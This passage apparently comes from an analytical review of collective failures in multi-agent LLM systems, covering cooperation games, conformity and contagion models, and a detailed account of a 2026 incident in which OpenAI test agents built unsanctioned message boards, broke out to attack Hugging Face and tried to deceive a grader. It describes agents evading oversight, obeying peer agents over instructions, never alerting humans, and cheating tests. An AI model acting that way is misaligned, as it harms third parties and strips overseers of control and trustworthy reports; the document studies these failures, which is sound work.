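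Part of that ability is coordination. When Piatti and colleagues prevented the four best models from talking, overuse rose by 22%. Anthropic's agents also had no way to communicate when they flooded a shared job queue. But individual foresight seems to matter more. In Piatti and colleagues' study, groups survived longer if their model chose a sustainable catch more often when asked on its own, and this rate explained 92% of the variation in survival time.

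Piatti and colleagues also found that reminding agents that the resource would shrink if everybody took more than a certain amount extended survival by an average of four months. They attribute this to universalization, which is moral reasoning based on what would happen if everybody acted the same way. But the reminder also gave the agents the sustainable amount, and not having to calculate it could also explain the longer survival. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) uses the same wording, so the two explanations are just as hard to separate there. More recent research, including *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), examines whether agents in GovSim can govern themselves.

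A different game seemed to show that better reasoning makes agents less cooperative. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave seven agents 20 tokens in each of 15 rounds and let them contribute any number to a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so an agent that contributed *c* tokens earned

(20 − *c*) + 1.6*C*/*N*,

where *C* is the total contribution and *N* is the number of agents sharing the pool. If all seven share one pool, each token contributed returns only 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it. Everybody is better off if all contribute, but each agent earns more by giving nothing. The agents couldn't talk, though they could join a group whose members were able to reward and punish one another.

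Llama-3.3-70B, which isn't a reasoning model, contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, about as much as people did in an earlier experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4, and in 69% of cases it was a free rider, giving 5 tokens or fewer. Its agents earned about 40 tokens per round, the same as if nobody had contributed. One o1-mini agent explained that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff.

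The evidence that reasoning itself causes these failures is mixed. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. Free-riding was 7%, 0% and 30% respectively, but the high-effort result comes from a single run. Differences in training could explain the gap between o1-mini and Llama at least as well as differences in reasoning.

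In GovSim, a selfish agent that plans ahead has a reason to leave fish in the lake so it can catch more next month. In the public-goods game, the same agent has no direct reason to contribute unless others will reward or punish it. Better reasoning can therefore lead to restraint in one game and free-riding in the other, with no change in how well agents coordinate. The free-riding looks more like low propensity than low ability, as did o3's withholding of information it could have shared without losing anything.

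Newer agents sometimes do the opposite of free-riding. *AI agents are learning to work together* (i24NEWS, 2026) reports that METR, a research organisation, has documented agents that gave up their own chances of completing a task to benefit the group. These are individual cases, so they don't show that free-riding has become rarer.

### Better agents in a badly organised team

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) argued in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* that poor coordination won't disappear as models improve, because weak models aren't its only cause. They studied seven popular frameworks for building teams of agents, working with six expert annotators on more than 200 tasks. The final version of the paper includes more than 1,600 annotated records of agents at work.

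Their classification has 14 kinds of failure in three groups: flaws in system design, breakdowns between agents, and inadequate checking of results. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their conclusion that better base models "will be insufficient to address the full taxonomy", because even an organisation of sophisticated individuals can fail if its structure is flawed. That conclusion was a forecast based on the models of 2025, and a list of failure types can't show how quickly each type declines as models improve.

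*Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a more recent study, suggests that at least some of these failures persist. It applied the same classification to agents that could consult a stronger model. In software repair, when the agent did not decide for itself when to consult, many failures involved agents ignoring the advice they received. Such failures were less prominent in a second benchmark, τ²-bench. A language model did the classifying, and its main label matched the human one in 87.5% of the 40 cases that people checked.

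*Ask Your Advisor* also points out that several of these failures can't occur unless agents communicate. An agent working alone can't ignore a colleague's advice, so letting agents communicate can increase the number of recorded coordination failures even if their skills stay the same and the team completes more of its work.

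## Conformity, spread and the number of agents

A collective failure can also appear because a group has grown, even if its agents are no more skilled than before. Some thresholds of this kind depend on how many agents take part, and others on how many agents each one influences. If a failure appears when a company deploys a new model, the cause may be that the company is also running more copies.

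### A game with two words

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of group size with a naming game, in which copies of one model choose between two words, such as "short" and "tall". At each step, the software picks two agents at random, and each chooses a word without knowing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent then sees what its partner chose and keeps a record of its last five encounters. The instructions don't mention the rest of the group, and agents earn no points for wider agreement, but almost all groups end up using a single word.

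The short memory made it possible to study very large groups. Each encounter has four possible outcomes (two words for the agent and two for its partner), so an agent has 1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4⁵ = 1,365 possible records. Flint and colleagues extracted each model's probability of choosing each word given each record, then used those probabilities to simulate the agents. The simulations closely matched games that the models played directly.

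Flint and colleagues studied groups of 24 agents and compared how often an agent picked a word in its first encounter with how often whole groups settled on that word. Across four models and eleven word pairs, interaction amplified some biases, so that groups favored a word more strongly than individual agents had at first. It also created new biases. For example, GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but their groups settled on "African" more often. Interaction reversed other biases. Llama 3.1 agents at first preferred "straight" to "gay", but their groups settled on "gay".

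A reversal is possible because an agent's later choices depend on what it has seen, and a model may switch more readily to one word than to the other. The agent's first choice, made with an empty record, doesn't reveal how readily it switches. A simpler theory, in which each agent has a fixed preference, predicts the amplification but not the other two effects.

Larger groups were also more predictable, which a coin-tossing example helps explain. Suppose each agent starts by tossing a coin, and the group settles on the favoured word unless more than 60% of the tosses go against it. In a small group, more than 60% often do, but in a large group the tosses nearly always split close to evenly, so the group almost always settles on the favoured word. The table compares this example with the results for GPT-4o.

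| Agents | GPT-4o groups that settled on "African" | Coin-tossing groups that settle on the favoured word |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 50% |
| 10 | 72% | 83% |
| 100 | 98% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

The 60% limit is arbitrary, and in the real game, chance also affects what happens after the first choices. But the example shows how a group can become predictable just by growing.

Above a critical size, every simulated group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size was two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Qwen's QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White". Llama groups reversed from "straight" to "gay" only when they had six or more agents. The same model can therefore have different thresholds for different words, so these thresholds can't be levels of skill.

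They may not be sharp breaks either. In the coin-tossing example with 1,000 agents, the other word still has a chance of about one in ten billion, which is too small for any practical number of simulations to reveal. Llama's reversal also looks gradual. The share of groups choosing a particular word rises with group size, and six is probably the size at which it passes 50%.

Flint and colleagues stress that this bias is a gap between what agents initially prefer and what their groups choose within the game, not misalignment with human values. Agents with real tasks might behave differently, because the prompt asked the model to predict what a player would do so that it would be less likely to trigger safety training. When agents could give short reasons for their choices, larger groups again had stronger biases, but Flint and colleagues have not yet established whether reversals occur in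 that version.

### Majorities that sustain themselves

In the naming game, agents meet one at a time. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) instead showed each agent the opinions of the whole group. At each step, one of 50 agents saw a list of which of two opinions each of the others supported, then said which it supported. Agents had no memory, even of their own previous answer. The study covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels and cats against dogs.

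Two forces explained the agents' choices. One is conformity, the tendency to follow the majority, and the other is the model's own bias towards one of the opinions. If *m* is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, an agent chooses the first with probability

½ · [1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The strength of conformity is β, and *h* is the bias, which is positive if the model favours the first opinion.

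A large group settles where *m* = tanh(β(*m* + *h*)). If β = 2 and *h* = 0.2, an agent facing an evenly split group picks the favoured opinion 69% of the time, and a group that starts evenly split ends up with about 99% of its members holding it. But if more than about 72% of the agents start with the other opinion, conformity outweighs the bias, and 94% of the group ends up holding that opinion.

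With the same bias and β = 1.5, the group always returns to the favoured opinion. A group can get stuck on the other one only if β is greater than 1 and the size of *h* is less than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) · artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. This limit is 0.14 for β = 1.5 and 0.27 for β = 2, so a bias of 0.2 prevents the failure in the first case but not in the second. A gradual rise in conformity can therefore make possible a lasting failure that was previously impossible.

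By this formula, groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a Gemini 2.5 model and about 30% with GPT-5-mini. De Marzo and colleagues then started groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side, and the formula correctly separated the pairs where the groups stayed there from the pairs where they recovered. The researchers call the stuck groups misaligned, meaning that they hold a different opinion from the one they would choose from an even start. As in the naming game, the disfavoured opinion isn't necessarily worse by human standards, and the choice between cats and dogs has no right answer.

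Temporary pressure can also have a permanent effect. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a group of 50 Gemma agents discussing how to classify gender. The group's opinion flipped and stayed flipped after the 35 had left. On renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. For some pairs, stubborn agents numbering less than 10% of the group were enough to flip its opinion. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly found that removing an established belief is harder than preventing it. Two groups of identical agents can therefore behave differently because of their histories, and a test that always starts from an even split would miss this.

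More capable models tended to conform more, which would push more opinion pairs into the range where groups get stuck. This seems to offer limited support for a skill threshold. De Marzo and colleagues compared a larger and a smaller model in each of three families, and conformity rose markedly only in Qwen2.5. In the other two families, the larger models also had slightly stronger biases, which make it harder for a group to get stuck.

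### How large a group can agree

An earlier study, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), connects group size to skill more directly. It used a similar game in which agents had no reason to prefer either of two options. For most models, conformity (β) weakened as the group grew, because agents followed a small majority less reliably when the list of opinions was longer. A group of *N* agents quickly reached full agreement only if β was above roughly ½ ln *N*, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

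The largest group that could agree was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, and more than 1,000 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This limit grew roughly exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A failure that requires hundreds of agents to agree without a leader would therefore have a skill threshold. The relationship isn't exact, though, since GPT-4o is newer than GPT-4 Turbo but had a much lower limit.

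The strongest recent models seem to have passed this threshold. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) repeated the measurement with six models and found no upper limit for Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. Its estimates for older models differ greatly from the earlier estimates (about 900 agents for GPT-4o, for example), so the exact limits are unreliable. Whether a model has a limit at all is more informative.

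Itkin attributes the limit to agents misreading long lists. When the prompt gave GPT-4o the number of agents on each side, the limit disappeared. But when Itkin asked only which opinion was more common, GPT-4o did equally well on lists of any length, and De Marzo and colleagues found that length had little effect on simple counting. The model may therefore be able to count the opinions but fail to do so when asked for its own opinion. If so, adding a sentence to the prompt could raise the limit as much as using a new model would.

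These results are compatible with those of the naming game, where larger groups became more predictable. Each agent in that game deals with one partner at a time and remembers five encounters, so it doesn't have a longer list to read when the group is larger.

### When a behaviour spreads

A harmful behaviour doesn't need a majority if it can pass from one agent to another. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, adapted a standard model of epidemics to describe this, partly to explain how agents might have influenced one another during the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose that an affected agent contacts *d* others before it recovers or somebody stops it, and that each of them adopts the behaviour with probability *q*. On average, it passes the behaviour to

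*R* = *d* · *q*

other agents. Each of those passes it to *R* more, so the expected total, including the first agent, is

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

as long as *R* is below 1. If *R* is above 1, the sum has no limit, and the behaviour can keep spreading until few unaffected agents remain. With ten contacts per agent, the results are:

| Chance of adoption per contact | *R* | Average number of agents affected |
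|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 8% | 0.8 | 5 |
| 9.5% | 0.95 | 20 |
| 12% | 1.2 | No limit in an unlimited population |

In a small test, it is difficult to distinguish agents that adopt a behaviour 12% of the time from agents that adopt it 8% of the time, but the behaviour can spread out of control only in the first group. Even in that group, about two thirds of outbreaks would die out by chance while still small, so a few harmless incidents don't show that *R* is below 1.

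The threshold applies to the product of contacts and adoption, so a company can cross it by connecting its agents more closely, without changing the model. The company can also get back below the threshold by correcting affected agents sooner. If an affected agent makes contacts at a steady rate, correcting it in half the time halves *R*.

The chance of adoption can be high even when agents rarely start the behaviour themselves. Wu and colleagues gave agents the record of a half-finished harmful task and told them to continue. Across four model services, the agents carried out the harmful action in 40% to 95% of 20 scenarios, compared with 0% to 5% in normal tasks. If every contact had a 40% chance of adoption, three contacts would bring *R* to 1.2. But Wu and colleagues placed the record directly in the agent's history, which is probably more persuasive than a message from an unfamiliar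 agent. They didn't measure whether the agents would pass the behaviour on and didn't observe a cascade.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents pass ideas on. They put six agents in a coding team and gave one of them a prompt that promoted an ideology and told it to spread the idea by direct message. Another language model had improved such prompts over several generations by keeping the ones that spread best. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if its memory file clearly advocated the ideology at the end.

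A prompt about AI welfare spread among agents running every model compared except DeepSeek V3.2. Those agents did not write the idea to their memory files, apparently because they lacked the skill. A prompt about AI supremacy over humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Harmful ideas generally spread less well than benign ones, and more capable models tended to be less susceptible, with exceptions. Progress in models may therefore lower *q* for this kind of failure, but the models also differ in training, so skill may not be the reason.

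Ideas spread much less when the first agent could reach only one other, which had to pass them to the rest. To study longer routes, Papadopoulos and colleagues let pairs of agents talk briefly and then wiped their conversations, so an idea could survive only in the agents' files. Some ideas lasted for ten steps, but their content often changed. A message about the importance of American technology turned into one about the Linux software the agents ran on. The altered messages spread just as well, so a behaviour can keep spreading after it loses whatever made it harmful.

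A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune, so a developer can move a group across the threshold without changing its agents' skill. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

Agents can also influence one another without an explicit message, although the influence may fade as it passes along a chain. In Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues' *Thought Virus* (2026), the first of six agents in a chain was instructed to love a particular number, chosen because it made the model more likely to name lions as its favourite animal. None of the conversations mentioned lions. After the agents talked to one another, the first named lions 427 times as often as normal, and the last 3.1 times as often. Part of this increase came from talking about numbers at all. Compared with agents that had discussed random numbers, the first agent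 named lions about 20 times as often, and the last about twice as often.

The effect on honesty was small. In a chain of three agents, numbers chosen to make the first agent more or less truthful changed its accuracy on a test of common misconceptions by an average of 1.0 percentage point. The difference fell to 0.4 points by the third agent. A chain can't show exponential growth, because each agent contacts only one new agent, so *R* can't exceed 1. A network in which every agent talks to several others would better test whether the bias can spread faster than it fades.

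*Contagion Networks* (2026) reports a growth factor of 1.39 for three connected agents, which is above the threshold of 1. But this figure is hard to compare with *R*. One agent's influence on another averaged about 0.2, so two neighbours contribute only about 0.4. The remaining 1 seems to come from each agent's influence on itself. If so, almost any positive influence between agents would give a total above 1. Replacing the agents' judgements with coin tosses still produced an average influence of 0.13, so some of the measured effect is noise.

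The simple formula for *R* also assumes that every contact has the same chance of success. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* found that adoption follows an S-shaped curve, which is typical of behaviour that people copy only after seeing it from several others. Beliefs spread further in networks with tight clusters, where agents hear the same claim from more than one neighbour. Several affected agents in the same cluster could then start a cascade, even though one alone might do nothing.

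### The same mistake without any contact

Correlated failures can occur without any agent influencing another, because copies of one model tend to make similar choices in similar situations. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set topic, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

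These coincidences are mostly harmless, but the same uniformity can overload a shared resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that requested a slot 30 times per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

This kind of failure has a threshold set by capacity. If a server can handle 300 requests per second, ten agents that each send 30 will use all of its capacity, and an eleventh will overload it. A test of one agent would show how often it sends requests, but not the harm this causes when many agents do the same. Better programming skills could make the problem worse, since an agent has to know how to automate its requests before it can flood the queue.

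Correlation also makes large failures more likely without making individual agents less reliable. Suppose each of 100 agents fails 2% of the time, and the system breaks down if at least ten fail at once. If the agents fail independently, the system breaks down less than once in 10,000 attempts. If they always fail together, it breaks down once in 50. An average of two agents fail per attempt in both cases, so measuring the average failure rate wouldn't distinguish the two systems.

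Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on protocols, but warns that it would work only if the agents were inclined to collaborate. In another of its experiments, agents could communicate while each created something impressive, yet more than half built either compilers or ray tracers, which simulate light. Agents with similar projects ran into similar problems. Agents could also communicate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. They still all defected at the same time.

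Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different models. Using several models, even from different suppliers, may add less variety than it seems, though. De Marzo and colleagues found that most pairs of models, including those from different companies, tended to lean the same way on the same questions. They attribute this to overlapping training data and similar alignment goals.

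## The Hugging Face incident and the growth of unsanctioned coordination

Agents that developers keep apart can still fail together if they find their own way to communicate. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them shared a message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

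OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation. Agents may have just become good enough at coordinating, or the behaviour may have been growing for some time before anybody recognised it.

### Ten weeks from the first note to the alert

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the first message dates from May 12. An agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note on a server that many agents used to download software, asking any agent that found the file to upload it. The table combines OpenAI's summary with its longer technical report.

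| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | One left a note, and others found such notes and added their own | – |
| About May 26 | Some reached the internet, partly with information from the notes | One internal team saw message board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | Agents in a hacking test scanned the internal network | Responders traced this to agents using a message board, but advised that the test could continue |
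| July 4–8 | Heavy activity took the server down | Staff rebuilt the server, which erased the board |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new board | – |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems | – |
| July 19–20 | Agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure | An alert started an investigation, which linked the agents to the attack |

People at OpenAI therefore saw parts of this behaviour almost eight weeks before the company understood it. The leaders who dealt with the July outage did not realise the message board existed or why it mattered. Even the July 19 alert flagged unusual use of credentials rather than agents talking to each other.

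OpenAI normally uses monitors that read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made it after studying what the agents had written. Still, the incident seemed sudden at least partly because nobody was monitoring the agents' reasoning.

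### How the group grew

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), traces the main board to an agent that had concluded its task was impossible and asked others for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

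OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those on the board were at most 6% of the total. Early on July 11, about a fifth of the agents on the board were involved in the attack on Hugging Face. Then one agent showed that it could read files on the company's servers, and by the afternoon more than 90% had joined.

This was a sharp jump, but it happened within hours and among the same agents, so better coordination skills can't explain it. The discovery gave the agents an opportunity, and news of it spread through the board. Once the board existed, the group may also have been above the threshold at which a behaviour keeps spreading from agent to agent.

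Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the 90% figure doesn't mean that nine in ten OpenAI agents would join such an attack. The board may have made its members behave worse, or it may mostly have brought together agents that were already misbehaving. Showing the same board to randomly chosen agents would help separate these explanations.

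### Impossible tasks and long runs

Most agents turned to the board when they were stuck. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The other 700 tasks made up the remaining 7%. An unsolved task was therefore

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. The creators of ExploitGym estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, so many agents were probably working on tasks with no legitimate solution. A test with only solvable tasks might have produced very little communication from the same agents.

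Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Some had far larger budgets than OpenAI's products allow, and many ran for several days. More reasoning may make agents better at finding partners or more willing to break rules, but a longer run also gives an agent more chances to come across the board. If the chance is 0.1% at each step, an agent will find it in about 1% of runs with 10 steps and 63% of runs with 1,000 steps. Participation could therefore rise steeply with reasoning effort even if agents' skill and willingness stayed the same.

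### What the agents learned in training

Agents looked for help because they faced impossible tasks and long runs. OpenAI believes they turned to one another because of multi-agent training, in which its models learn to hand work to other agents through an official tool. The models seem to have carried this habit over to tasks where the tool was switched off.

In rare cases during training, an agent left a note on a shared system, often as a reminder to itself. Another agent found the note, inferred that others were present and began using the system to communicate. Training then reinforced the behaviour. The software developer Willison (2026) also suspects that training is key to what went wrong.

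OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it is based on a review of past training runs, not an experiment. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the multi-agent tool and one without, and compare how often they leave notes for other agents. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues doesn't help settle this, because it didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

To see how the behaviour developed, OpenAI searched the agents' written reasoning from a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. OpenAI reports in its technical account that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

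There are at least three possible reasons for the rise. The model may have become better at using a channel, or training may have made it more willing to use one. The shared server may also have filled up with notes, so later agents found more worth replying to.

The outage provides a partial test of the third explanation. Rebuilding the server erased the old notes, but agents were communicating again within about 20 hours of the first new test runs, and they no longer needed an existing board to do so. OpenAI says the agents that created the new board came from a model it had trained while the old one was in use, so the model had probably learned the habit in training. The quick return doesn't show whether training had mainly increased the model's skill or its willingness. The new tests also included many impossible tasks, which gave agents a reason to look for help.

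### Motives and borrowed goals

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the program that graded the tests, or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
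| Obtaining credentials or infrastructure that agents could share | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Following an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most of these agents seem to have joined because they hoped to pass the test, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. The classification is rough, though, because Wijk and colleagues had no time to check it in detail and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of their analysis. Agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

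Individual cases show how one agent's goals could replace another's. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions didn't cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Others took their peers' behaviour as a reason to carry on, including one that reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

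Some agents also gave up their own chances of passing by running experiments that could reveal how the grading worked but would probably make them fail. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little computing budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of free-riding, which was common among reasoning models in the public-goods game. If OpenAI is right about training, these agents may have learned to treat any agent they met as a colleague.

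A few agents refused to take part. Others objected to particular tactics, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But in about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none alerted one.

### An organised but error-prone group

The agents divided work on a scale that no laboratory experiment had shown. One agent with a large budget took over from the board's founder and sent hundreds of assignments. While active, it issued about a tenth of all assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Other agents searched for credentials, maintained shared tools or coordinated parts of the attack.

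The agents also developed rules as problems arose. They used words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to stop one another from interfering with shared resources. When the board became too crowded, two agents independently invented personal mailboxes, and the second version caught on. After one agent mistakenly posted under another's name, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically. Nineteen agents had signed 429 messages by the end of July 13, although at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking it.

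Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even in a very long run. One reason is that when an agent breaks its own run, it can't use what it learned, but the rest of the group can.

Coordination often failed, though. Agents ignored requests to pause, blocked one another's work and overwrote files that others had asked them to leave alone. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and took their silence as consent. Another followed a peer's suggestion to try forcing a system reset and never came back. The others then warned everyone not to try it again.

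The most serious mistake was the whole group's belief that the grader would also check how they had obtained the hidden codes for their tasks. They had concluded this after reading the research paper that introduced ExploitGym. Within hours, agents had found a way to work out the codes, but the group spent the next few days trying to deceive this check and attacked Hugging Face partly to learn more about it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes they already had.

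The group therefore did serious damage without being especially good at coordinating. It needed a way to pass one agent's discovery to hundreds of others, and enough members who would act on it. A group better at questioning shared assumptions might have stopped much earlier, but it could also have cheated more successfully.

### The internal model and GPT-5.6 Sol

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes the internal model as similar in scale to Sol and says it trained the model for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things.

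The main set of transcripts from agents that used the board contains 1,074 from the internal model and 122 from Sol. If 5% of the 700 attackers ran on Sol, that is about 35 agents, or 29% of the Sol agents on the board, compared with 62% for the internal model. Sol agents would then have been about half as likely as the internal model's agents to join the attack once they had found the board. The comparison is rough because the percentages are rounded and Sol agents may have had smaller budgets or arrived at different times.

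The share of each model's agents that found the board would be more useful, but calculating it requires the number of agents launched with each model. The investigators don't report that number, and OpenAI withheld some quantities about the runs as confidential. If about 90% of the agents had run on the internal model, that model would account for about 90% of the transcripts even if agents on both models were equally likely to join.

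The two models also played different roles. According to OpenAI, agents running the internal model developed the main attack. One Sol agent repeated a break-in method that others had worked out, and another used a stolen credential from the board. So agents that might not have managed the attack alone could still contribute to it.

Later agents needed even less contact. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that in a separate test on July 19, agents running another internal model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next model, but was trained differently.

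If the internal model was more likely to join, the cause is more likely its training than its size, since the two models are similar in scale. But OpenAI also trained it to persist for longer, and it may have been better at hacking. OpenAI ran other models in the same tests, but the investigators don't compare their behaviour. They traced 99 of 100 sampled messages to agents running the internal model or Sol, so the other models can't have contributed much to the board. We don't know which models these were or how many agents ran them, so we can't tell whether they lacked the ability, the willingness or the chance to join.

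### Other agents that found one another

Another group of agents, which identified themselves as OpenAI's, used a little-visited German wiki as a message board. They posted 18,000 messages under 3,700 names in six weeks, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). Willison dates the first posts to May 24, less than two weeks after the first note on OpenAI's server. The researchers who studied the wiki told Fortune (2026) that these agents had permission to use the web, so they could reach it without breaking out of isolation.

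Agents built on another company's models have also coordinated without permission. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test. Agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and agents using GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The count includes harmful actions by single agents, but Anderson notes that Mythos 5 agents also used public code repositories to coordinate across runs.

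Several cases in one summer could mean that the latest models had passed a threshold. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, argues that agents will increasingly create their own communication systems as they become more capable. That may be right, but companies were also training agents to work together and giving them longer tasks. The Hugging Face disclosure also gave researchers a reason to look for more cases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers soon found more sites where agents had gathered.

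### A new ability or a growing habit

The records fit a gradual build-up of coordination better than a sudden one. The first step took little skill, as an agent left a file where others could see it, using access OpenAI had already provided. Agents were doing this in May, and the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat afterwards in the training run OpenAI examined.

There may still be a threshold below the ability of these models. OpenAI's records begin with agents that could already write notes, recognise other agents and reply. Researchers could test whether weaker agents can do the same by giving several generations of models the same impossible tasks, budgets and shared server in a securely isolated setting. Some groups should start with an empty server and others with an active board, since creating a channel may take more skill than joining one.

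The attack required advanced skill in hacking, not in coordination, because the agents had to find weaknesses that nobody had discovered before. Agents that coordinated well but hacked poorly would have filled the board with messages without harming Hugging Face. The incident may therefore mark the point at which agents became good enough at hacking for their existing habit of communicating to become dangerous.

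The agents' surroundings mattered at least as much. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do, and the agents ran without the instructions and controls that customers' agents receive. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that using ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. The result is preliminary and measures attempted break-ins rather than unauthorised messages. But a reduction of that size would lower a misbehaviour rate of 20% to below 0.2%, with no change in how well the model can coordinate.

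## Why a failure can be absent and then appear suddenly

The attack on Hugging Face seemed sudden partly because OpenAI took weeks to recognise what its agents were doing. But even with perfect monitoring, a collective failure could be absent in one generation of agents and common in the next. A joint action may need so many steps to go right that it almost never works until agents are very reliable. A test's scoring may hide steady progress. Agents may hold back until they expect to succeed, or something they share may change the behaviour of many agents at once. Each explanation predicts different evidence, and not all of them involve a threshold in coordination ability.

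### When every step has to work

Suppose that a joint action takes ten steps, such as finding a partner, agreeing on a plan and passing on a password, and that agents get each step right with probability *p*. If mistakes are independent and one mistake ruins the attempt, it succeeds with probability

*p*^10,

and at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*^10)^100.

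| Reliability at each step | Average steps completed before a mistake | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 100 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 70% | 2.3 | 3% | 94% |
| 90% | 5.9 | 35% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 90% | almost 100% |

Agents whose chance of succeeding at each step, *p*, rises from 70% to 90% become twelve times as likely to finish. With one attempt, the chance of finishing passes 50% when *p* is about 0.93. With a hundred attempts, the chance of finishing at least once passes 50% when *p* is about 0.61. More attempts therefore lower the threshold, so unreliable agents can produce a failure that a short test of the same agents would miss. The rise stays about as steep, with the chance climbing from 10% to 90% as *p* goes from 0.79 to 0.99 with one attempt and from 0.50 to 0.69 with a hundred.

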